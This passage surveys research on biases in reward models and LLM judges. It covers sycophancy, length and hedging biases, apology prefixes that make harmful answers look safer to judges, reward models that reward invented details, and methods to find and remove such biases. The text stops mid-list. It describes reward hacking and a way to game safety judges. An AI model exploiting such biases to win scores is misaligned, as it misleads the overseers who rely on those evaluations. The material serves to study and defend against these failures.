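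Zhang and colleagues therefore also manipulated the data. They deleted every pair containing a given feature, such as bold text, from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the answer with the feature always won. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the dataset, a few hundred at most, the reward model's win rate for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, 0.14% raised it from 51% to 71.5%. So few examples probably suffice because the two answers in each added pair differ only in the feature, and the cleaned dataset has no counterexamples. Ordinary data, where both winning and losing answers contain formatting, would probably need more.

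### "I am a woman"

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short identity statements to the start of answers. They trained their own reward models on public datasets, including one built from Reddit posts, where upvotes show which reply readers preferred. In their main example, a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on requests for legal advice scored an answer that began "I am a woman" higher than the same answer without the statement 98.8% of the time.

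Much of this effect may have nothing to do with gender, because "I am a man" also beat no statement 93% of the time. A neutral first-person opening would have been a useful control. Comparing the two statements directly avoids this problem, and "I am a woman" beat "I am a man" in 90.5% of pairs.

When two answers were identical, the one with "I am a woman" in front of it ranked first nearly every time, but the effect was much smaller when the answers differed in quality. The model normally ranked the better answer first 79% of the time, and it still did so 61% of the time when only the worse answer began with the statement.

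The bias seems to come mostly from the data. The base models differed in which identities they favoured, but after training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "I am a woman" over the other gender statements, and most favoured "I am black" over the other racial ones. Models trained instead on a dataset of machine-written answers from Anthropic favoured answers with no statement of identity, and usually favoured "I am white" over "I am black". Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the effect on accuracy by adding copies of the training pairs that had random statements attached but kept the human choice. These reward models date from Llama 2 and earlier, so the effect may differ in direction and size in current ones.

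### Five reward models under the same tests

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic measurements, in *One Bias After Another*. They tested an older DeBERTa-based reward model and four newer ones near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by how often they score the better answer higher. Three of the newer models belong to the Skywork-V2 family, in which an automated search found the preference for extra spaces.

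The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. The test for sycophancy added "I think the answer is...", followed by a wrong answer, to questions that the reward model otherwise got right.

| Reward model | Prefers the concise correct answer to the wrong one | Prefers the padded correct answer to the wrong one | Agrees with the user's wrong suggestion |
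|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when they were equally long, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was longer. The newer models favor shorter answers. Their developers selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. The new bias is a fault because padding a correct answer makes these models prefer a wrong one. It would be reasonable if they only preferred the more concise of two correct answers.

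On the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, though, the same four models tend to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. Padding a correct answer still lowers its score, at least in mathematics, so these correlations alone don't show that the models reward length.

All five models also penalise hedging. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", they chose it over a confident wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The penalty may be defensible when the hedged answer is correct. But when two answers are equally wrong, the hedged one is better, and Skywork-Llama-8B chose it only 0.7% of the time on multiple-choice mathematics.

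The order of the options in a question also affected accuracy. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between A, B, C and D. On mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 to 17.2 points for the others. DeBERTa did best when the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first than last.

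The last bias they report, toward the writing style of particular language models, is less certain. They took the probability that each of ten language models assigned to an answer, subtracted the median for the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward. A positive correlation means that the reward model tends to give higher scores to text that is more typical of that language model than of the others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest was 0.37.

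The reward models may favour familiar styles, or the answers in those styles may be better. The test compares existing answers, and comparing versions of the same answer rewritten in different styles would be a better way to tell. The results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. All five reward models had their highest correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. That includes DeBERTa, which is older than Qwen2.5 and so can't have learned its style from training data. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B also gave slightly lower scores to text typical of its own base model.

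### Apologies in front of harmful answers

LLM judges often decide which of two models is safer. A safe model usually apologises when it refuses a dangerous request, so a judge can learn to associate apologies with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 by adding "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer without changing the rest. For example, an answer containing ten tweets that promote a conspiracy theory would become an apology followed by the same ten tweets.

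Judges comparing the safety of an answer and a copy with an apology added should have called a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy as safer more often than the original, by a margin of 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points.

In a second test, closer to normal use, the judges compared answers from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to every answer from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. As with the identity statements, the cue had much less effect when the answers also differed in other ways. But 15 points is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models, and a developer could gain that much by having its model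 apologise before it complies.

The order of the answers had the largest effect in this second test. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second answer by 29 points, while Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18.

Length had little effect on the judges' choices. Rewriting one model's answers to be longer without changing their meaning shifted its win rate by at most 2.5 points for any judge. By contrast, in the AlpacaEval data, the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words and the others 239. The results may differ because longer AlpacaEval answers usually contained more information too, and because safety may depend less on detail than helpfulness does. Judges of general quality could still have a length bias.

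Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models, is harder to isolate because a strong model's own answers may really be better. Zhang and colleagues' work suggests that formatting explains part of it. They ranked eight language models with a reward model based on Llama, then again with a version trained to ignore bold text and lists. In the second ranking, all four Llama models dropped and all four models based on Claude or GPT-4 rose. One small Llama derivative still ranked above a version of GPT-4. They attribute this to family preference, but a ranking can't establish that.

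Checking a judge against human verdicts doesn't reliably reveal these biases. If most of the safe answers in the test data contain apologies, a judge that relies only on apologies will often agree with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more often with people weren't consistently less affected by the cues.

They also combined three judges by majority vote, including two chosen partly for favouring opposite positions. This reduced the effects of both order and apologies but eliminated neither. Voting works best when judges err in different directions, but two of these three strongly favoured apologies when the answers were otherwise identical.

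Another option is to have a second model review the verdict. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise biased verdicts and explain the problem so that the judge could reconsider. Their 8-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by an average of 18.5% across eight judges and four biases (length, order, majority opinion and emotional tone).

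### When a trained model picks up the bias

A reward model's bias can spread to a language model trained on its scores, as OpenAI's goblins did, but it doesn't always. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the standard method, training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

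where β is the strength of the training. If answers with some feature always score *g* more than answers without it, and nothing else differs, it follows that

new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(β*g*)

Suppose β*g* is 1, so the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. A model that agreed with a user's false claim in 30% of its answers will do so in 54%. A model that agreed in 0.1% will do so in 0.27%, and a model that never agreed still won't. So a reward model's preference for extra spaces may have no effect on a model that never writes them. Strong training can still make a rare behavior much more frequent. If β*g* is 5, the 0.1% becomes 13%.

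Real scores also vary among answers that share a feature. Weak training spreads the feature if answers with it score higher on average. With strong training, the highest scores matter most, so sycophancy can spread even when agreeable answers score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely well. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement above correction, and that this gap predicts whether sycophancy rises.

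Formatting meets these conditions easily, because most models already use lists and bold text and can add more without improving the content. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with their biased reward models, the language model used more lists and bold text, even with the reward model whose training data had contained neither. The bias grew faster when the reward model repeatedly scored new answers from the language model as it changed than when it scored one batch at the start, because each round of answers contained more of the newly favoured formatting to reward.

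A reward model that penalises hedging doesn't always make a model trained with it overconfident. Skywork-Llama-8B penalises hedging heavily in the tests by Fein and colleagues, but when Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used it to train a small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the model's stated confidence didn't change. When they also subtracted points for every 100 tokens to keep the answers short, the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

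They think that once length no longer raises scores, training exploits another bias instead. A simpler explanation may be that hedges add words, so a length penalty rewards a model for dropping them. Either way, the repair would have looked successful if only length had been tested.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, because training leads the model to write answers unlike those in the set. To find out, researchers have to train a model, or at least have the reward model choose among many new answers, and then measure several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another.

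### Removing a bias from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues' own repair, mechanistic reward shaping, changes a finished reward model without retraining it. It relies on the idea that a model represents some features as directions in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text. For length, the method works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of padded and concise correct answers to the same questions.
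2. Run the reward model on each answer and record the activations *h* in the last layer, just before it computes the score.
3. Subtract the average for the concise answers from the average for the padded ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that stands for padding.
4. For every new answer, remove the part of *h* that lies along *p*, then compute the score as usual.

The last step replaces *h* with

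*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

where α is normally 1. In many reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights *w*. The repair then lowers the score by α(*p* · *h*)(*p* · *w*), which is the strength of the feature in this answer times its weight in the score. If these are 3 and 0.5, the answer loses 1.5 points.

The repair raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. Skywork-Qwen-8B improved from 71.0% to 81.4%, but the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. A fall is the right outcome for a model that had been relying on length, but DeBERTa now does no better than chance at this task.

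For hedging, the repair cut the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to almost zero. The models still preferred a direct answer when they identified it as correct, but less reliably. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B's rate of preferring the direct version in such cases fell from 100% to 59.9%. The repair therefore probably removed some useful preference for directness.

Removing the directions for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical benefit also looks small for the newer models. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the length repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with the repaired reward models, so we don't know whether language models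 trained that way would inherit less bias.

Position bias shrank a lot in DeBERTa but hardly at all in some of the other models. The method did not fix sycophancy. On one set of questions, removing the direction for agreement cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut the model's acceptance of valid corrections to its own mistakes from 57.0% to 16.8%. The activations for agreeing with a true suggestion and with a false one are too similar for the method to remove one and keep the other. Fein and colleagues expect removing a single direction to fail for model style too, because style is entangled with content.

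### Training on edited answers

Mechanistic reward shaping works only on biases that someone has already identified. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, a training method that instead starts from the features that should matter and is meant to keep everything else from affecting the reward model's scores.

First, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites good answers to be worse in one of these qualities and bad answers to be better in one. Each original and its rewrite form a training pair with a known winner. CROME also makes pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Neither is useful there, so the pair counts as a tie, however much the two differ in length or style. Finally, CROME keeps only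 the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence, and adds them to the original data.

For pairs with a winner, the training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For ties, it minimises

tie loss = −½[log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)]

where *d* is the difference between the two scores and σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that gives extra points for length pays this penalty whenever the tied answers differ in length.

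With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, CROME raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. Accuracy rose by 8.5 to 9.7 points on safety, reasoning and the harder chat questions, but did not improve on the ordinary chat questions. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of answers without changing their meaning, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.1%. When the better answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, CROME chose it 83.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the ordinary reward model. On RewardBench 2, however, CROME did slightly worse than the ordinary model on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

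Srivastava and colleagues then trained a language model with each reward model, and the length problem largely remained. The model trained with CROME wrote answers only about 4% shorter than the one trained with the ordinary reward model. It won 78.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, but only 59.9% after a statistical correction for length. This 18.6-point gap is smaller than the 25.3-point gap for the ordinary reward model, but it suggests that much of the model's apparent advantage still comes from longer answers. ODIN, an older method that learns a separate score for length, almost halved answer length, but the resulting model won only 38.5% of its comparisons.

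CROME's reward model can also inherit biases from Gemini, its helper model. If Gemini lists confidence or a particular layout as a mark of quality, training on the edited pairs will make the reward model favour it. The reward model beat Gemini by 2.9 points on RewardBench, so it isn't simply a copy, but it could still share Gemini's biases. Srivastava and colleagues' main tests also don't measure agreement with users or a preference for particular models' styles, the two biases that Fein and colleagues found hardest to remove.

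## How does an automated search find biases in a reward model?

Wang and colleagues ran their search on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that likes extra spaces, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the LLM judge. By their definition of a bias, the two models have to disagree about an attribute. If *R(A)* is the average difference in reward and *J(A)* is the judge's win rate for the version with the attribute, a bias requires

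*R(A)* > 0 and *J(A)* < 0.5

The second condition excludes some real effects. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised its score by about 0.9, whichever rewriter added the phrase, but the judge preferred the version with the phrase half the time (a win rate of 0.50). The phrase clearly affects the reward model's score, but this definition doesn't count the effect as a bias because the judge didn't favor the version without the phrase.

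### From sampled answers to proposals

Wang and colleagues wrote one-line summaries of 20 topics, such as debugging Python code, interpreting a dream or affirming a user's belief in a conspiracy theory. A language model turned each summary into a set of user prompts, and the search treated each topic separately. Six open-weight language models, five of them with 9 billion parameters or fewer, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

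Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed attributes that might explain the order. Before showing it the scores, Wang and colleagues reversed them by subtracting each one from the highest in its group, so answers that scored 5, 3 and 0 appeared with scores of 0, 2 and 5. They asked the model which features were more common in the answers shown with low scores. A language model tends to look for faults in answers labelled as low-scoring, so reversing the scores steers it towards faults in answers that the reward model scored highly.

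Each proposal had to describe a single feature that could also occur in answers to other prompts. The search merged proposals that meant nearly the same thing and kept 64 for each topic.

### Selection and mutation

The search then improves these proposals over five rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts (16 in the first round and 32 in later ones), have a rewriter add each attribute to answers, and measure the change in reward.
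2. Drop up to 40% of the attributes, starting with those that lower the reward most, but keep any that raise it.
3. Have the judge compare the two versions, and drop up to 30% of the attributes, starting with those it likes most, but keep any it dislikes.
4. Keep the 16 attributes nearest the Pareto frontier (10 in the last round).
5. Have a language model write four variations on each survivor, using the survivor's history and the other survivors as context, and start the next round with both the survivors and the variations.

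Calls to Claude were the main cost, so the judge runs after the reward model and evaluates only the attributes that have not already failed.

The Pareto frontier contains every option that no other option beats on all counts. Suppose three attributes have these results:

| Attribute | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | 0.45 |
| B | +1.0 | 0.05 |
| C | +0.8 | 0.30 |

B has a larger reward difference than C and a lower win rate with the judge, so C is not on the frontier. A and B are both on the frontier because A has the larger reward difference and B has the lower win rate. The search takes the attributes on the frontier first, then finds the frontier of those that remain, and continues until it has filled its places. This avoids having to decide how many points of reward are worth a given change in win rate. It also lets attributes that the judge only slightly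 disfavors, such as A, survive alongside ones it almost always rejects.

The first round tests 64 attributes and each of the other four adds 64 variations, so the search tests up to 320 attributes for each topic. Each later round also retests the surviving attributes on a new sample of prompts, which helps to remove those that did well by luck. The researchers then validate the remaining attributes on prompts that the search didn't use.

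### When the judge shares the bias

A search that requires the reward model and a judge to disagree can miss even a strong and widespread bias if the judge shares it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, every reward model favoured bold text, but so did GPT-4 Turbo, so a search with GPT-4 Turbo as its judge would probably have missed that bias.

The search can also make the opposite error, reporting a good preference as a bias because the judge dislikes something that most people find useful. It detects disagreement between two models, and Wang and colleagues point out that the same method could compare any two reward models or judges, even if neither is better. Using judges from several companies would help only where their biases differ. Asking people to compare the final pairs would be a better check on false alarms, and it would be affordable because so few candidates remain,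 but it could not recover a bias that the judge had already filtered out.

### Seventeen candidates, ten confirmed

The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts with three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). In case one rewriter made a mistake, they required each candidate to show an effect with at least two. They doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values, multiplied by 17 to correct for the number of candidates, and required the result to be below 0.01. Ten candidates passed this test for both the reward model and the judge.

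The table gives some of the results, with the lowest and highest figures from the three rewriters.

| Attribute | Topic | Reward difference | Judge win rate | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously from conversations | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Yes |
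| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Yes |
| Encouragement to document observations or gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 | Yes |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 | Yes |
| Long bullet points instead of short, punchy lines | Ideas for TikTok | +0.27 to +6.37 | 0.18 to 0.33 | No |

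A difference of 1.2 is fairly large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a 77% chance that a person would prefer the answer with the attribute.

Two of the ten confirmations are weaker than they appear, because the reward model's result and the judge's result can each be confirmed with a different pair of rewriters. Encouraging a conspiracy theorist to gather evidence raised the reward when GPT-5 mini or Claude wrote the encouragement, but not when Grok did. The judge disfavored GPT-5 mini's and Grok's versions, but not Claude's. So only GPT-5 mini's rewrites show the conflict that defines a bias. The same is true for the other weak confirmation, describing the mistakes that get people caught. The remaining eight show the conflict with at least two rewriters.

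The measured effect of an attribute can depend greatly on which model rewrites the answers. Adding long bullet points raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting and by 0.27 when Claude did. This attribute was also hard to add, since a check found it in only 77% of the rewritten answers, compared with more than 90% for every other candidate.

In principle, both answers in each pair are rewrites. To save money, Wang and colleagues rewrote only the version with the attribute and used the original answer as the version without it, assuming that few originals already had the attribute. That assumption holds for most candidates. But another of the ten confirmed attributes is praising vigilance as responsible scepticism, and about a third of the original answers to conspiracy theorists already did this. Using the originals also removes the protection against side effects of rewriting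 that RATE gets from its second rewrite.

Another problem is that many of the original responses were bare refusals, and adding almost any relevant sentence to such a short answer might raise its score. In one pair, the rewrite kept "I can't help with that" and added advice to see a mental health professional. Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen pairs for this attribute and three for the mistakes that get people caught, and five of these six start from a refusal. Adding a placebo sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the effect comes from the attribute itself.

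### Triple spaces

The search arrived at the description "triple spaces between words" over four generations. The first round probably could not have proposed it, because that round describes differences between sampled answers, and none of the sampled answers in the researchers' check had triple spaces. Four other candidates, including "Hope this helps!", were also absent from the samples. Mutation can find such attributes because each variation only has to be a plausible change to a description that already works.

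By the end, the results from the reward model and the judge differed more clearly for triple spaces than for any other candidate. The reward rose by 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 with the three rewriters, while the judge's win rate was 0.02 each time. The edit is also unusually clean because it leaves every word in place.

The effect depends heavily on the topic, however. Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, including those where the search had found nothing:

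| Topic | Change in reward from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

Triple spaces clearly raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly lowered it on 7. The decreases were larger, so the average over all 20 topics is only about +0.07, and a test that pooled them would have found almost nothing.

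Odd spacing may make the text harder for the reward model to process and pull every score towards the middle. That would raise the scores of bad answers and lower those of good ones, and small language models probably do worse on conspiracy theories than on emails. Comparing the effect on high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompts would test this. If the explanation is right, it would be misleading to describe the search's finding as a preference for triple spaces.

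### A special case of something broader

The unsourced quotation better illustrates a description that is too narrow. It came from prompts about plausible events that never happened, where an honest model would say that it can't confirm them. In one original answer, the model said it could not verify whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* had added a feature. The rewriter invented a quotation from the game's maker, "No crossplay changes", and added it to the answer.

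Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model was responding to invented details in general, not just invented quotations. Before they saw the test results, they wrote a broader description by hand. They also told the rewriter not to change whether the answer refused or complied. Invented details raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotations did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is 2.52 higher has a 93% chance of winning a comparison. The judge's win rate was 0.156.

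This bias matters more than triple spaces because language models already invent details. A developer who relied on the narrow description and trained the reward model to ignore unsourced quotations might leave it rewarding made-up dates and statistics. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the attributes and the pairs at the end of a search, even when the statistical results are sound, because a description may be a special case of the real bias or just something that tends to occur with it.

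### Evolution against a single round

To see whether repeated rounds help, Wang and colleagues compared three settings, each with 320 proposals per topic. One used five rounds with four variations per survivor, another used three rounds with eight, and the last tested all 320 in a single round. For the single round, a language model expanded 64 initial proposals into 320 without seeing any test results. The settings needed similar amounts of testing. Before removing duplicates, five rounds involved about 11,300 combinations of an attribute and a prompt, and the other two settings about 10,200.

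A simple count of biases would favour a search that found the same one ten times in different words, so they scored each setting with a measure that discounts repetition:

diversity-adjusted bias strength = sum over *i* of *R(A_i)* × (1 − greatest similarity to a stronger attribute)

The measure ranks the attributes from the largest reward difference to the smallest and calculates their similarity from text embeddings of their descriptions, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If the strongest attribute has a difference of 2 and the next has 1.5 but a similarity of 0.9 to the first, the second adds only 0.15. Two attributes whose descriptions have little in common, such as a fake quotation and a fake search result, may still reflect the same underlying bias, which the measure does not detect.

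The search did best with five rounds, followed by three and then one. Wang and colleagues cite this in their abstract as evidence that evolution outperforms a single round, and they kept the claim in the version presented at ICML 2026. The evidence is weak, though, because they ran each setting only once, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed. The trend was roughly the same across topics, but Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more runs. Political opinions, the topic where the search had found the triple-space bias, was not among the six, so these runs apparently didn't find that bias again.

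### Training a model to propose biases

Wang and colleagues' search starts over for each reward model and topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a particular reward model's choices, so it can propose attributes for new answers immediately.

An explainer model reads two answers and proposes which behaviours earned the higher-scoring one its extra points. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. For the reward model FsfairX, training a small Qwen explainer to prefer successful explanations over failed ones raised its success rate from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o, which had written the explainer's initial training examples, succeeded 36% of the time.

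The explainer's output for 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, suggested six possible biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own context, broadening the scope, sounding decisive and adding precise statements of uncertainty. These are closer than triple spaces to the biases researchers already knew about. This may be partly because He and colleagues' training data included two datasets chosen to cover known forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the developers wanted.

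The two methods also differ in how they decide what counts as a fault. He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help select descriptions of behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality, whereas Wang and colleagues' judge compares actual answers. A description can mislead. For example, stating uncertainty is often good practice, but in He and colleagues' example the rewriter adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an answer with no basis for the figure. A judge that compared the original and rewritten answers could detect this.

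He and colleagues then added the six behaviours to losing answers in preference data and retrained three reward models to keep preferring the original winners. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral-7B. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases added only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. Targeting added 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for a small Skywork model. On a second bias benchmark, it produced larger gains of 4.4 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.3 for FsfairX.

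### Steering towards misjudged answers

Both of these methods depend on a language model to suggest an attribute. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model itself to find answers that it scores incorrectly, without describing what is wrong with them.

A misjudged answer has to meet two conditions. It must be clearly good or clearly bad, and the reward model must score it as if it were the opposite. To find bad answers with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write harmful or unhelpful text. At each step they take its *k* most likely next tokens and choose the one that maximises

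reward(prompt, text so far + token) + α × log(probability of the token)

The first term steers the answer towards a high score, the second keeps it fluent, and α sets the balance between them. The answer should still be bad, because the search picks only tokens that the badly trained model was likely to write anyway. To find good answers with low scores, the search starts with a well-trained model and steers towards low rewards. Both searches take a shortcut by using the reward model to score unfinished answers, although it learned to score complete ones.

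Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models trained with two sets of safety data. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check whether the answers were still good or bad as intended. REFORM found more good answers with low scores than two simpler methods, which were making random edits and asking a language model to vary chosen attributes. It was about as effective as those methods at finding bad answers with high scores.

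Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained reward models on these failures. They took the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, which earlier work suggests have the most influence on it, and generated variants of both answers. They added any variant that reversed the ranking to the training data with the correct label. The new reward models were more robust when a language model padded the test answers or repeated, capitalised or misspelled the harmful words in them. In the version published in 2026, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary answers.

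Without a description of what the failures have in common, it is hard to tell whether a bias matters, look for it in another model or check that retraining removed it. A developer who only wants a more robust reward model may not need that description. The misjudged answers can also differ from the originals in many ways at once, so they aren't counterfactual pairs. Their labels are less certain too, because the retraining assumes that a well-trained model's answer is still good after the reward model has steered it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the examples to improve their quality.

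The two approaches could complement each other. A language model that proposes attributes is limited by the answers it reads, and REFORM could supply answers that ordinary sampling rarely produces. The search could then describe what these answers have in common and test each description on counterfactual pairs.

### Reading the preference data instead

Researchers can also look for the source of a bias in the human choices that trained the reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyse such data with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features.

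They compute a text embedding for each of the two answers in a pair and subtract one from the other. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset and uses about four to describe the difference between any two answers. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method keeps it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature. The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

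P(first answer wins) = σ(*a* + *b* × feature + *c* × difference in length)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model, and *b* shows whether people tended to choose the answer with the feature when both answers were the same length.

The first steps don't use the human choices, so a developer could also run them before paying people to compare the answers, to see which preferences the dataset could measure. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally formal, a reward model can't learn anything about formality from the data.

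Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the feature with the largest effect was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In strong examples, typically one answer properly refused a toxic request and the other was unsafe, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. But in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory examples.

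The LMArena result also led to a simple repair. A small Llama reward model trained on the original data chose the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the human choice in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, accuracy rose to 46.2%, and performance on other skills did not measurably fall. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because changing those labels changed the reward model. The repair could also teach a model to favour refusing harmless requests, so a developer who copied it would still want to test for that.

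Most of the other findings are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and some descriptions are easy to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 points lower, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability when the user has asked about it. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices.

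This method would probably have missed the triple spaces, because it can only find features that vary in the existing answers, and an embedding designed to capture meaning may barely change with spacing. It also can't show what a particular reward model learned from the data. But it finds what people preferred without using an LLM judge, so it can reveal a bad preference that a reward model and an LLM judge share.

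Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to analyse the reward model's activations. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers that differed in style to find the features that respond to style, then suppressed those features while the model was scoring. Accuracy on the hard questions in the RM-Bench benchmark rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. But they already knew which bias they wanted to remove. Wang and colleagues tried to use such features to discover unknown biases. Their first experiments were less successful than the search with language models, but they think the approach deserves further study.

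## How does an automated search find biases in an LLM judge?

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for an LLM judge's biases using correct answers as the standard, because a search that uses the judge as its standard can't find the judge's own biases. The judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer in each pair, and another model rewrites the wrong one to show some attribute. If the judge picks the wrong answer more often after the rewrite, the attribute may have misled it.

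### From seven known biases to new ones

The other model, which Lai and colleagues call the teacher, rewrites the answers and also proposes the biases. In the main experiments, the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B. The judges were seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because running the full search on commercial models would have cost too much.

The search starts with a library of seven biases that researchers already knew about. Length, position, emotional tone and appeals to authority can all sway a judge, as can the name of a well-known model or a claim that experts have polished the text. The seventh is a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is right. Each round then works as follows:

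1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair from RewardBench to reflect a bias drawn at random from the library, without changing its final answer.
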